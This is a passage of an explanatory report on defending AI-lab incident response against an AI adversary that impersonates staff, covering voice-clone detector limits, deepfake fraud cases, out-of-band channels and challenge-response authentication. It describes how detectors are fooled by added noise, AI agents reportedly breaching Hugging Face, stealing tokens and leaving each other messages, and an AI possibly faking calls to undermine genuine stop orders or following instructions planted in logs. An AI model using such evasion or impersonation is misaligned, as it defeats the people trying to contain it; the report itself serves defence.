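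Noise can also help an attacker. King describes detectors that had learned to rely on the perfect digital silence in generated clips, so an attacker could defeat them by adding background noise. Other detectors failed after very small changes to a speech system whose output they had been trained on. People may also tolerate noise in a cloned voice. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026) reports research in which listeners understood clones in noise better than the original speakers.

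Some results are better. In *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026), two detectors wrongly flagged only 1.7% and 0.4% of the seconds in forty genuine one-minute meeting excerpts. But the share of whole calls with at least one false alarm could be considerably higher, and the researchers did not test the meeting audio over a phone line. Most detectors also take a complete recording as input, whereas the engineer has to decide while the caller is still on the line.

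### What a flagged call means

Suppose a laboratory puts a detector on its phone lines that catches 90% of fake calls and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Judging by the evidence above, that would be very good performance on real-world calls. How much the team can trust the detector depends on what share of the calls are fake.

If 1 call in 200 is fake, most of the calls the detector flags are again genuine. Only 18 of every 217 flagged calls, about 8%, are fake.

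Now suppose an adversary is targeting the team and 200 of every 1,000 calls are fake. The detector flags 180 of the fakes and 40 genuine calls, so a flag is now right about 82% of the time. But it passes the other 20 fakes along with 760 genuine calls, so about 2.6% of the calls it passes are fake. That may be tolerable for a question about the meeting time, but a pass from the detector is a poor basis for reconnecting a dangerous model.

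| Share of calls that are fake | Flagged calls that are fake | Passed calls that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 8.3% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 5 | 81.8% | 2.6% |

The same arithmetic works for any starting odds. The detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine calls, so a flag multiplies the odds that a call is fake by 18. It passes 10% of fakes and 95% of genuine calls, so a pass divides those odds by 9.5. If the odds are 1 to 4 before the check, a pass lowers them to 1 to 38. However, nobody in the middle of an incident knows the starting odds.

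An adversary can also keep trying. If each fake call had an independent 10% chance of getting through, seven calls would give it a better than even chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a clone that fails once will probably fail again, but this doesn't help the defenders much because the adversary can change the voice system, add noise or, if it has a copy of the detector, test its clones before calling. Once it finds a clone that passes, it can use it repeatedly, and the 90% figure no longer applies to the calls the team receives.

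Having the engineer listen as well as running a detector may not add an independent check. The 2026 survey of AI voices cites research in which people and detectors tended to fail on similar fakes, while Müller and Choong cite another study in which the mistakes of people and detectors were complementary. Until this is settled, a team shouldn't multiply the two error rates and assume that almost no fakes get past both.

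Detection is still useful as a warning. A flagged call gives the engineer a reason to pause and use a check that does not depend on how the caller sounds, and a cluster of flagged calls could alert the whole team that someone is impersonating its members. Investigators can also run several detectors on a saved recording afterwards, without a caller pressuring them. But a caller whose voice passes detection should still go through every check that an important order requires.

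Even a perfect detector would show only whether a machine had produced the sound. Some people who have lost their speech to motor neurone disease talk through clones of their own voices, and the detector would correctly flag such a colleague's voice as synthetic every time she called. It would also pass a human impostor who imitated her voice well.

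## Which checks failed and which held in real impersonation frauds?

Finance staff have dealt with faked colleagues for years, and several public cases include enough detail to show what the target checked and whether it helped. In many payment frauds, as in the 02:00 call, someone senior asks for something unusual and wants it done before anyone else gets involved. Some of the people who paid had doubts and looked for confirmation, but they got it from the fraudsters.

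### A meeting full of fakes

A finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message in the name of the company's UK-based chief financial officer. It concerned a "confidential transaction", according to CFO Dive, a trade publication. The employee was suspicious at first, but a video meeting reassured him because the other people on screen looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. Police said that every other participant was an impersonation and that the fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported.

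The employee made the 15 transfers the fake finance chief asked for, sending HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. According to Dezeen, a design magazine, he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January 2024.

The employee responded to his doubts by checking several people's faces and voices, which would have been reasonable ten years earlier. But whoever sent the invitation had supplied all of those faces and voices. Asking headquarters exposed the fraud within one conversation, and would probably have done so before the first transfer too.

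### The chief executive and the lawyer

The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment of three men on 5 November. ("Super intelligence" is the department's phrase for what the indictment calls artificial intelligence.) Prosecutors allege that the men and their accomplices took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. No court has tested these allegations. Police in Spain and the UK arrested the men between June and September, and the US is seeking their extradition. Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026) reports that lawyers for one of them deny the charges.

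ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method, based on court documents. The fraudsters emailed someone in the accounts department in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential transaction. They followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to copy the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The impostor then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm. Another member of the group played the lawyer and eventually told the employee where to send the money.

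Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* quotes the indictment at more length. One email reached an employee of a New York investment bank on 8 October 2024 through an electronic signature service. It came with a non-disclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call that day. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so looking up the name would have confirmed that the lawyer existed and worked at the firm, but not that he was the man on the phone.

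One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", meant to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. The legal reason given for the secrecy was that the company being bought was publicly listed. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the non-disclosure agreement, the lawyer was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody had signed yet. An employee who had been about to ask a colleague would then feel that he was going behind the chief executive's back.

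The New York employee believed the story and authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office, the staff who process payments, stopped it. Prosecutors allege that the group used the same approach the following month on a Rhode Island bank, which lost about $2.68 million. Both banks met the same kind of pretext, but only the first had somebody outside the conversation who intervened. Prosecutors don't explain in the indictment why the back office stepped in. It may have had a rule about new recipients, or somebody may have noticed something odd.

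### A help desk that asked nothing

Some fraudsters don't need to sound like anyone in particular. Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that an intruder got into its network in August 2023 by phoning its help desk, which the IT company Cognizant ran. According to Clorox, the caller claimed to be an employee who had no password, and the help desk provided a new one without verifying the caller's identity. It also reset the employee's second sign-in factor, which protects an account if the password leaks. Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant responded that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it had performed reasonably, and not to manage cybersecurity.

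Help-desk agents seldom know employees' voices, so an impostor may not need to imitate one. Caller ID is weak evidence too. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment USA v. Habeeb Audu Alade Kazeem Sodiq et al* (2021) alleges that callers to banks used a service that displayed the real account holder's phone number and could alter a caller's voice to suit the person he was impersonating.

The help desk may be the easiest target at an AI laboratory. An adversary at level 1, with only public information, can gain a working staff account through one successful reset. If the account belongs to an administrator of the identity provider, the adversary could go straight to level 3. Responders also make the help desk's job harder when they revoke access tokens and change passwords across the company, because dozens of genuine employees may then call, locked out and in a hurry.

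### Three attempts that failed

In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that the sender used an unfamiliar number, mentioned a big acquisition, and asked the executive to be discreet and get ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The executive then received a call in a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent, but he noticed that the voice sounded slightly mechanical. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the call ended.

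Fraudsters targeted the advertising group WPP in the same year. According to an internal email obtained by the Guardian, they opened a WhatsApp account with a photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of WPP's agencies. In the meeting, they played a voice clone and YouTube footage of another executive and posed as Read in the text chat. They wanted the agency head to set up a new business so they could get money and personal details. WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, including the agency head, but did not explain how they detected the fraud.

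LastPass, which makes a password manager, reported in April 2024 that an employee had received WhatsApp calls, texts and at least one voicemail with a cloned voice of its chief executive. The company did not normally do business on WhatsApp and the messages pressed for a quick response, so the employee ignored them and reported them to the security team.

| Case | Pretext | Channel | What the target checked | What decided the outcome |
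|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup | Confidential transaction | Message, then video meeting | Familiar faces and voices | He paid; headquarters exposed the fraud afterwards |
| New York investment bank (alleged) | Confidential deal | Email naming a lawyer to call | Not public | He authorised the wire; the back office stopped it |
| Rhode Island bank (alleged) | Confidential deal | Same routine | Not public | The bank paid |
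| Clorox (alleged) | Lost password | Call to the help desk | Nothing, by Clorox's account | The help desk reset the sign-in |
| Ferrari | Secret acquisition | WhatsApp, then a call | The title of a book | The caller did not answer |
| WPP | New business | WhatsApp, then Teams | Not public | The agency head did not comply |
| LastPass | Urgent contact from the chief executive | WhatsApp | Whether the channel was normal | The employee reported it |

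### Confirmation supplied by the caller

At Arup and in the alleged lawyer scheme, the fraudsters provided the second opinion themselves. Heaton argues that the second voice was there to stop anyone checking. That seems right, because someone who has spoken to both the chief executive and a lawyer may feel that two people have vouched for the deal.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the second voice helps to detect fraud. Suppose the odds that a request is fraudulent are 1 to 4. A real lawyer would confirm 95% of genuine deals, and a fake lawyer would confirm every fraudulent one. The lawyer's confirmation therefore multiplies the odds of fraud by 1/0.95, which leaves them at about 1 to 3.8. Now suppose the employee asks a colleague of her own choosing, who would confirm 95% of genuine deals and wrongly confirm 5% of fraudulent ones. This colleague's confirmation might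 feel no more reassuring than the lawyer's, but it divides the odds of fraud by 19, which leaves them at 1 to 76.

The same reasoning applies to the engineer at 02:00. Agreement in chat, or from a "security lead" whom the caller adds to the line, should hardly change his mind if one adversary could have faked it all. He can get better evidence from a person or record that he reaches without using anything the caller gave him.

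The Ferrari executive never left the call, but his check was still independent of the caller because he chose the question and the fraudster had no way to look up the answer. Unlike a call to headquarters, this check depended entirely on the fraudster not knowing about the book.

### Secrecy and the missing colleague

Secrecy was part of the pretext at Arup, at Ferrari and in the alleged lawyer scheme. An older trick achieved something similar without AI. In a court paper from the US Department of Justice, an investigator describes someone who posed as the general counsel, or chief lawyer, of a private equity firm and contacted four companies in which the firm had invested. The impostor referred to a nonexistent internal investigation of the firm's senior employees. A story like that gives the listener a reason not to ask the people who could expose it. The impostor used the same phone number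 with all four companies, so a brief conversation between two of them might have raised suspicion.

Not every fraud needs secrecy, though. The caller to Clorox's help desk apparently didn't, because a password reset is a routine job that one agent does alone. The LastPass account stresses urgency and does not mention confidentiality. Secrecy seems to matter when the target would otherwise consult someone.

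A request for secrecy is also an unreliable warning sign, because real acquisitions are confidential and insider trading law is a good reason for discretion. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* treats a request to act quickly and quietly as a red flag. That is good advice for an accounts department, but during an AI incident it would flag many honest instructions. If responders think an agent can read the team's chat, the real incident commander will tell them to hurry and to keep the plan out of the chat.

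A narrower test may work better for responders, which is whether an order for secrecy excludes someone who could object. An engineer told "Don't discuss this in chat" can still ask someone in person or by phone, but one told "Don't discuss this with the incident commander" can't check with the commander at all. An honest colleague should rarely need to give the second order, and an engineer could reasonably refuse to act on it until he had spoken to the commander or a deputy.

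### When a new channel helps

Moving to another channel should disrupt a fraudster who has prepared for only one, but some fraudsters use several. At LastPass, the employee left WhatsApp and went to the security team, and at Arup the deception ended after a question to headquarters. In the alleged lawyer scheme, the fraudsters themselves moved from email to a call with the chief executive and then to one with the lawyer, which probably made the story more convincing.

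In another case, the target asked for video, but the impostor still managed to appear on camera. Frank on Fraud's *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud* describes a US indictment of three employees of Telekom Malaysia, a phone company. The alleged fraudsters had recruited a man to pose as a former employee in an exit interview with human resources. When the interviewer asked him to join by video, they bought him a better laptop and used software to put the former employee's face over his. According to the blog, the scheme began to unravel at that point, so the request may have helped in the end.

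The interviewer switched from voice to video but was still talking to the same person, and an adversary with the right software can fake video too. Calling the former employee on a number from his old personnel file would have been a different kind of test, because the impostor would have had to control that phone. "Change the channel" is therefore too loose a rule. The new channel has to lead to a number or address that the target already had or found without the caller's help.

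### What the public cases leave out

These cases are a poor sample of impersonation frauds, because companies have little reason to publicize their losses. Hong Kong police did not name the company when they described the Arup fraud in February 2024, though Fortune (2024) named Arup as the victim in May. In the $129 million case, prosecutors identify the companies that paid by industry and location only. They list just six losses, which total about $31.9 million by the calculation in Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). The losses that make up the other three quarters or so of the alleged total have not been publicly described, so nobody outside the case can tell what those victims checked.

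Failed attempts are probably even harder to count. The indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies, most of which presumably never paid. Some employees will have refused after a careful check, while others may have deleted the email or been on holiday. The refusals would be much better evidence about which checks work than a handful of anecdotes, but they aren't public.

The failed frauds that become public also tend to make good stories, like that of the Ferrari executive who defeated a voice clone by asking about a book. If another executive asked a personal question and the fraudster answered it correctly, the victim might never mention the question, or might not want to. The Ferrari case shows that a personal question can work, but we can't tell from it how often one does.

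### How an AI incident differs from a payment fraud

A payment can usually wait. If the Arup employee had spent an hour checking a genuine transaction with headquarters, the company would probably have lost little. Some containment orders, such as a genuine order to cut off an active model, cannot wait that long. The advice to stop and verify therefore suits the order to restore network access, which can usually wait too, much better than it suits an order to disconnect.

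An adversary may also want delay. An AI system that is still copying files gains time whenever responders refuse a genuine stop order, so it might fake a few calls just to make the team distrust the real ones. The fraudsters above had no reason to do this, because they gained nothing when a company refused a genuine payment.

Banks also have a stage between approving a payment and sending it, and the New York bank's money was stopped there. An engineer with administrator rights may be able to reconnect a model with one command that takes effect immediately. Unless the laboratory has built in a second approval or a delay, no one can catch the engineer's mistake before the model is reconnected.

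The largest difference is what the adversary knows. According to WebJosh's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*, Arup stated that the fraud had compromised none of its internal systems, so those fraudsters were apparently working at level 1. The public accounts of the Ferrari, WPP and LastPass attempts do not describe stolen access either. An adversary with a token that can read chat messages might know which book the director recommended last week, what she and the engineer argued about on Tuesday and what he calls her dog. A question about the book still works if it came up over lunch and neither of them wrote about it afterwards. But people are unlikely to remember reliably which shared memories have left a written trace, especially at two in the morning.

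Access also removes the clue that the LastPass employee relied on. An adversary at level 2 can write from the director's usual account in the usual channel. Responders who suspect that their normal tools are compromised may also move to WhatsApp or personal phones, so an unexpected message there could well be genuine. Even the question to headquarters that exposed the Arup fraud could fail at level 3, if the employee sent it by company email and the adversary answered.

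## Which channels can a response team still trust?

The engineer at 02:00 can check the director's order only if he can reach her by a route the adversary does not control. Security teams call this an out-of-band channel, meaning one that does not depend on the systems that may be compromised. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-37 Mappings* reproduces a NIST security control that lists a physically separate network and the US Postal Service as examples. According to the control, a compromise of the ordinary channel will not affect an out-of-band one. That is true by definition, so the difficulty is finding out whether a particular second channel is separate.

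### Intruders on the response call

Human intruders already watch the people who are trying to remove them. Microsoft (2022) described LAPSUS$, a criminal group that stole data from companies and often extorted them. The group sometimes deleted a company's systems to trigger its crisis response, then joined the crisis calls and Slack and Teams discussions. Microsoft judged that this access showed the group how much the company knew and gave it somewhere to make its demands.

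A second group does the same, according to *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The two agencies updated it in July 2025 with agencies in three other countries. Scattered Spider's members "frequently join" response calls, probably to learn how the security team is hunting them and to find new ways in. They also search company chat and email for mentions of the intrusion. Sometimes they invent people, much as AISI's agent invented contributors, and give them accounts and fake social media profiles, so a responder who looked up an unfamiliar name on the call would find a plausible person.

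Neither account gives the number of cases, so it is unclear what "frequently" means. *To OOB, or Not to OOB?* (Hudak, 2022) mentions two more cases. In one, which an investigator described in 2016, an intruder reading the victim's email learned about the outside response team and targeted it. In the other, in 2022, an intruder at Uber announced the breach in the company's Slack.

All of these intruders appear to have been people. OpenAI and AISI do not report an AI agent joining a response call, but an agent with a suitable chat token could follow the discussion without impersonating anyone.

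Microsoft advised companies to watch for uninvited participants and to verify attendees "visually or audibly". Voice and face cloning have since made that check much weaker.

### What two channels can share without anyone noticing

Two channels that look different to their users can still fail together. A common reason is that they share an identity provider. Under Hudak's strict test, if a company runs on Microsoft 365 and Active Directory (Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts), Teams is not out-of-band, and neither is anything else that staff sign in to through Active Directory.

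Two services with separate sign-ins may still have the same administrators. Microsoft saw LAPSUS$ create its own administrator accounts in a company's cloud services, redirect all the company's email to one of them and remove every other administrator. If one person administers both the main chat and the backup, an intruder with that person's credentials may be able to take over both.

The channels may also share devices or a network. Many office desk phones send calls over the company's data network, so they can fail when it does. The security blogger malwarejake (2014) noted how hard it is to coordinate a repair when the internet phone system is down. A backup chat server can have a similar weakness if it runs in the company's usual cloud account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's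 cloud infrastructure. A backup server there could have been within their reach.

A separate phone is little help if its number comes from a staff directory that the adversary can edit. If an outside account sends its password reset links to a work address, anyone who can read the work email can take over the outside account. An attacker can also get from a personal account into a work account, because many people use a personal email account or phone number to recover their work account. LAPSUS$ broke into employees' personal accounts for this reason. Both groups also took over phone numbers through SIM swaps, getting the numbers moved to SIM cards they controlled.

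Responders can also link the new channel to the old one during the incident. If the commander posts the new channel's invitation in the old channel, an adversary reading the old channel can use it to join. For much the same reason, Microsoft recommends limiting who can see the written plan for separate communication.

A second chat app on the same work laptop may therefore add no protection. An adversary at level 4 controls the laptop, so it can read and send messages in both apps. At level 3, it controls the identity provider and can sign in to both apps if they use the company account. The second app helps at level 2, where the adversary has stolen tokens for the first app only, but a team that has just discovered an intrusion rarely knows the adversary's level.

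### How much a shared sign-in costs

Suppose that two channels each have a 5% chance of being under the adversary's control, and that the adversary must control both channels to fake an order and its confirmation. If the channels are independent, the adversary controls both in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of incidents, or one in 400.

Now suppose that 4 of those 5 percentage points come from an identity provider that both channels use. Whoever controls the provider controls both channels, so the adversary can fake the confirmation in at least 4% of incidents. Separate failures that coincide add only about 0.01 percentage points. The total is about 16 times as high as before, although each channel on its own is just as safe.

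Responders usually turn to the second channel when they know the first is compromised. The chance that the second is compromised too is then still 5% if the channels are independent, but about 80% if they share the identity provider.

Adding a third channel behind the same provider would barely change the 4%. Replacing the second channel with an independent one would help much more, even if the replacement were twice as likely to be compromised. The adversary would then control both channels 0.5% of the time, so a clumsy but independent backup may be worth using.

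These percentages are invented, and real channels are rarely independent. An adversary that controls one channel can use what it learns there to get into the other, so 0.25% is a best case.

### What official guidance recommends

Governments have recommended separate channels for years. In CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), the cybersecurity authorities of five countries listed communicating over the network under investigation as a common mistake and advised holding all communications out-of-band. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) asks US federal agencies to set up out-of-band coordination before an incident and to run the security team's systems separately from the rest of their IT. It also asks them to tell users about compromised machines by phone rather than email, to avoid alerting the intruder.

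Some newer documents say less about separate response channels. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* advised teams to prepare several methods of communication, including meeting in person and putting up paper notices. Nelson and colleagues, who wrote its replacement, recommend having ways to coordinate "in place in advance" but do not specify that these should be separate. The FBI and CISA's advisory on Scattered Spider describes the group joining response calls, but its recommended defences do not include a separate response channel either. A laboratory that relied on these two newer documents could easily miss the older advice.

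*5 critical gaps in incident response planning* (Fried and Toledo, 2026), by consultants at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, recommends a dedicated, tested channel on an independent platform, with a sign-in that does not rely on the company's identity provider. Microsoft adds that the plan should be usable for several days. CSF Tools' *SC-47*, which reproduces another NIST control, recommends naming alternative decision-makers and defining the limits of their powers, in case nobody can reach the usual ones.

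A team also has to decide when to switch to a separate channel. The Central Bank of Iceland's *The Need for Out of Band Collaboration* (2022), slides giving an IMF speaker's personal views, argues against trusting the normal channels even when they work, because it takes too long to prove that no intruder is in them. Hudak recommends switching automatically once an incident reaches a high severity or there are signs that someone has compromised the communication systems. An automatic rule seems right for an AI incident, because tired people then don't have to argue about how strong the evidence is. This is all expert advice based on past cases, not a measured comparison of teams with and without a separate channel.

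A response team can also use a separate channel to check data from the main one. *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2019), from MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attacks and defences, recommends this for industrial control systems. In an AI laboratory, the team could phone someone in the data centre to ask whether the machines that the dashboard lists as disconnected really are.

### Comparing the options

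The table compares five options against the four levels of adversary. The ratings are inferred from what each kind of access normally allows.

| Channel | Level 1: public information | Level 2: stolen chat tokens | Level 3: identity provider | Level 4: responders' usual devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting in person | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds, if phones and laptops stay outside |
| Calling a mobile on a number written down beforehand | Holds, barring a SIM swap | Same | Same | Fails if either phone is compromised |
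| Separately administered accounts | Holds | Holds | Holds, if password resets avoid company email | Fails on a compromised device |
| Encrypted messaging on devices kept apart | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds, if nobody has linked them to a work device |
| Handheld radio | Holds, unless the adversary has a transmitter in range | Same | Same | Same |

Meeting in person is the strongest option and usually the slowest. A team in one building can gather in minutes during the day, but at 02:00 it might take an hour, and a team spread over three countries cannot do it. A meeting leaves no record unless someone writes one. Keeping that record on paper is tedious, but an AI system cannot edit it. NIST's 2012 guide suggests writing in ink in a bound logbook with numbered pages, and working in pairs so that one person can take notes while the other does the technical work.

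The phone network is probably the fastest way to reach someone who is asleep. Who places the call matters a great deal, because a call to the engineer may come from anyone, but if he dials the director's number from a printed list, he should reach the director's phone. Malwarejake recommends keeping a few mobile numbers that belong to a role rather than a person, which also helps when someone else takes command overnight. Conference lines are less trustworthy than direct calls because anyone with the access details may be able to join. Phone calls leave no record of what people said unless someone records them.

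Separately administered accounts, such as a second email and chat service with its own sign-in and administrators, are good for sharing files and keeping records. They reach anyone with an internet connection, but the team has to set them up in advance. During a ransomware attack in 2019, the city of Baltimore told its employees to create Gmail accounts. According to Hudak, the number of new accounts created from one location set off Google's security alarms, and Google locked or deleted them all. Hudak recommends testing the backup at least once a year and suggests keeping tablets already set up to connect to it, so nobody has to remember how it works in an emergency.

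Encrypted messaging on spare phones is quick, works almost anywhere and can survive even at level 4. But people have to keep the phones charged and updated, and carry them when they are on call. They also have to avoid linking the app to their laptops for easier typing, because that would put the messages back on a device the adversary may control. According to the Central Bank of Iceland's slides, privacy apps do not let an organisation manage users or retain records properly. Hudak warns that staff who use their personal phones might have to hand them over in a lawsuit, which is a good reason for the laboratory to buy the phones itself.

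Handheld radios work instantly without accounts or the company network, but they seldom reach far beyond the site and leave no record. Anyone nearby can listen or talk on ordinary unencrypted sets, though an AI system acting over the internet would need control of a transmitter in range. Some devices sold as radios send speech over the mobile network or the internet and lose most of this advantage. Radio would suit data-centre staff who may have to cut power by hand, but it is no use for waking an engineer across town. For longer distances, MITRE's list of options, copied in Y-Security's *M1060 Out-of-Band Communications Channel*, includes satellite communications.

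For most laboratories, encrypted messaging on spare phones and a printed list of numbers are probably the best way to run the response. Meeting in person is worth the delay for an order that can wait and would do great harm if faked, such as an order to reconnect the model.

### AI tools inside the channel

Some AI systems may be in the response channel legitimately. An AI note-taker records everything said on a call and often saves the transcript in company storage, behind the usual sign-in. If a team moves its calls to a separate video service to escape a compromised identity provider but keeps using the note-taker, the adversary could still read a transcript of every call.

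A chat assistant that answers questions about the incident has to read the channel and may also be able to post there, so its access token is worth stealing. The agents at Hugging Face held a token of the type that such programs use. The assistant may run on the model that the team is trying to contain, or on a close relative of it. Copies of a model do not normally share memories, but the agents in July left each other messages wherever they could. An assistant may also follow instructions hidden in the material it reads, so an adversary could try to influence its summary by planting text in a log file.

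It would therefore be sensible to remove AI note-takers and chat assistants from the response channel as soon as someone declares an AI incident, and never to let them into the out-of-band channel. A person can take notes instead. Responders can restore the tools once they have established that the incident did not involve the tools' underlying model, hosting service or tokens.

The case against removing AI altogether is that people cannot keep up without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports that the intruding agents took roughly 17,600 recorded actions at Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would need 49 hours to read them all. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from the log, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate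 real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. AI had also helped it detect the intrusion.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. This also kept the intruder's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before they need it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. That should make refusals less likely, but using OpenAI's hosted models would still mean sending the logs to an outside company.

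A response team can't assume a model is trustworthy just because it runs locally. At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack and thought it might be one that anyone can download, so it could not have ruled out GLM-5.2. The agents had also broken into Hugging Face's own infrastructure, so a forensic model needs to run on a machine that the intruder has not reached.

Speed is a strong reason to use AI to analyse logs, but a much weaker reason to let it into the response channel. A forensic model can analyse a copy of the logs on an isolated machine, with no working credentials and no way to post messages. A responder then reads its findings, checks the important ones against the original entries and reports them to the team. This adds minutes to a job that would take days without AI. A laboratory whose own model has misbehaved should choose a forensic model from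 a different family if it can, to reduce the risk that the two share blind spots or that one hides the other's actions.

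## How can two responders prove to each other who they are?

A separate phone line or messaging account lets the engineer reach the director, but he still has to check that the person answering is her. He can call her back, ask about something only she would know, or use a code or cryptographic key that they set up earlier. The methods below run roughly from the simplest to the strongest, though the order depends on the adversary. If the adversary has read months of staff chat, for example, a call-back is much better than a personal question.

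Much of the official guidance concerns people signing in to computers. The current US rules are in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025). The rules carry over fairly well to two people on the phone, but a person, unlike a computer, may accept a wrong code because the caller sounds upset.

### Call-backs, personal questions and code words

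For a call-back, the engineer hangs up and rings the director on a number that a colleague recorded before the incident. The SANS Institute (2025), which trains security staff, also advises hanging up and using a trusted number when a call may be fake. The engineer should ask the director what she has ordered tonight rather than read the order out, because someone half asleep may say yes to anything. If the director knows nothing about the order, the engineer has exposed the impostor within a minute. If the person who answers confirms the order, he still can't be sure that person is the director.

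That is good evidence unless the adversary has taken over her number with a SIM swap, stolen the phone or put malware on it. NIST allows services to send sign-in codes over the phone network only as a "restricted" method, which means they must also offer an alternative. It advises them to check for warning signs such as a recent SIM change, which the engineer can't easily do. He also shouldn't count her familiar voice as a second check, since NIST does not allow even automated systems to identify people by voice. If nobody answers, he has no evidence either way.

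A personal question, like the Ferrari executive's, needs no preparation, but an adversary may be able to find the answer in the team's chat. NIST tells services not to use security questions such as the name of a first pet. An adversary that doesn't know the answer can also call the director, imitate the engineer's voice and ask her the same question. Real colleagues forget things too, so the engineer may reject the real director because she can't remember last week's lunch.

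SANS Institute also suggests agreeing on a code word that only a group knows. A caller who has only a cloned voice will fail this check. However, anyone who overhears the word can use it later, which is also why NIST does not count passwords as resistant to replay. The team should therefore change the word after each use, but during an incident that means sending everyone a new secret over channels they may not trust. The word also shows only that the caller is in the group or was told the word by a member. A code word is probably best saved for the first call of an incident, before the team has set up anything better.

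### Printed tables of one-time codes

Armed forces have long used printed tables to check who is speaking on a radio. NIST describes a civilian version called a grid card, a table of random numbers that both sides hold. For example, an engineer who wants to check a director's identity asks for the entry in row 7, column C. The director reads out six digits, the engineer compares them with his own card, and both cross out the cell. Someone who recorded the exchange can't reuse the digits, because the engineer will never ask for that cell again. A card with ten rows and ten columns therefore lasts for 100 checks. NIST requires the cards to be delivered securely, for instance in person or by post.

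A paper code card needs no battery and has no software to break into. Malware on the director's laptop cannot read a card in her wallet, unless she has photographed it and the photo has synced to her work account. The code proves only that the caller has the card or a copy of it.

Two people can easily keep track of the cells they have used. If a dozen people share one card, those who weren't on a call won't know which cells to cross out. After 20 overheard checks, an impostor who rang someone who had missed them all would have a one in five chance of being asked for a code it already knew. Each pair of colleagues therefore needs its own card, or the team needs a way to tell everyone which cells it has used.

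### Codes from a phone app

Schneier (2025), in *Pairwise Authentication of Humans*, recommends using a phone instead of the card. Alice and Bob meet in person and scan QR codes into an authenticator app, the kind many people use to sign in to websites. Both phones then hold the same secret, which they combine with the current time to compute a six-digit code that keeps changing. On a later call, Alice asks Bob for his code and compares it with hers.

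Having both responders' phones show the same code is quick to set up and stops a caller who has only a cloned voice. The main weakness is that whoever reads the code out first gives it away. An impostor can ring the engineer, say "you first", and agree that the code matches. The impostor can then ring the director while the code is still valid and use it to pose as the engineer.

Several of Schneier's readers objected that a code shows only that someone has the phone, without identifying that person. Another reader keeps the secrets used to generate these codes on two devices and stores an image of the QR code in a password manager. Someone who got into the password manager could compute the same codes without either device.

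### Challenge and response, step by step

In a challenge and response, the person checking supplies a new challenge each time, so there is no fixed code for an impostor to ask for. *OCRA* (M'Raihi, Naccache and colleagues, 2011) specifies one version for signing in and another for approving a particular transaction. The procedure below combines both versions for a phone call.

Before any incident, the engineer and the director meet and put the same secret key, a long random number, on a device each. At 02:00 they use it like this:

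1. The engineer's device picks a fresh random number, say 48210937, and he reads it to the caller.
2. The director types the number into her device, along with the order: "restore network access, cluster 7". The device adds her name and the time to the nearest minute.
3. Her device computes a keyed hash of all four items and shortens it to six digits, say 518204. She reads them out.
4. The engineer enters the order he heard. His device repeats the computation with its own copy of the key, and he goes ahead only if the codes match.

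A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a change of one letter gives a completely different string, and there is no practical way to work back from the string to the text. Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, so it does not show who computed it. A keyed hash mixes in a secret, so only someone with the key can get the right answer. The usual kind is called HMAC. It hashes the key together with the message, then hashes the key again together with the result. The whole computation is:

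code = Truncate(HMAC(K, N | B | m | t))

Here K is the secret key, N the random number, B the director's name, m the order and t the time. The bars mean the device writes the items one after another.

The hash is too long to read over the phone, so the device shortens it. M'Raihi and colleagues use the hash's last four bits to choose a starting point, take four bytes from there, drop the first bit and keep the last six decimal digits of the resulting number. They report that the best attack on such codes is to guess. A single guess at six digits has a one in a million chance of being right. NIST lets a service allow up to 100 wrong answers in a row before it disables the device, which raises the chance to about one in 10,000. An engineer on the phone can stop after three wrong answers, which limits the chance to three in a million.

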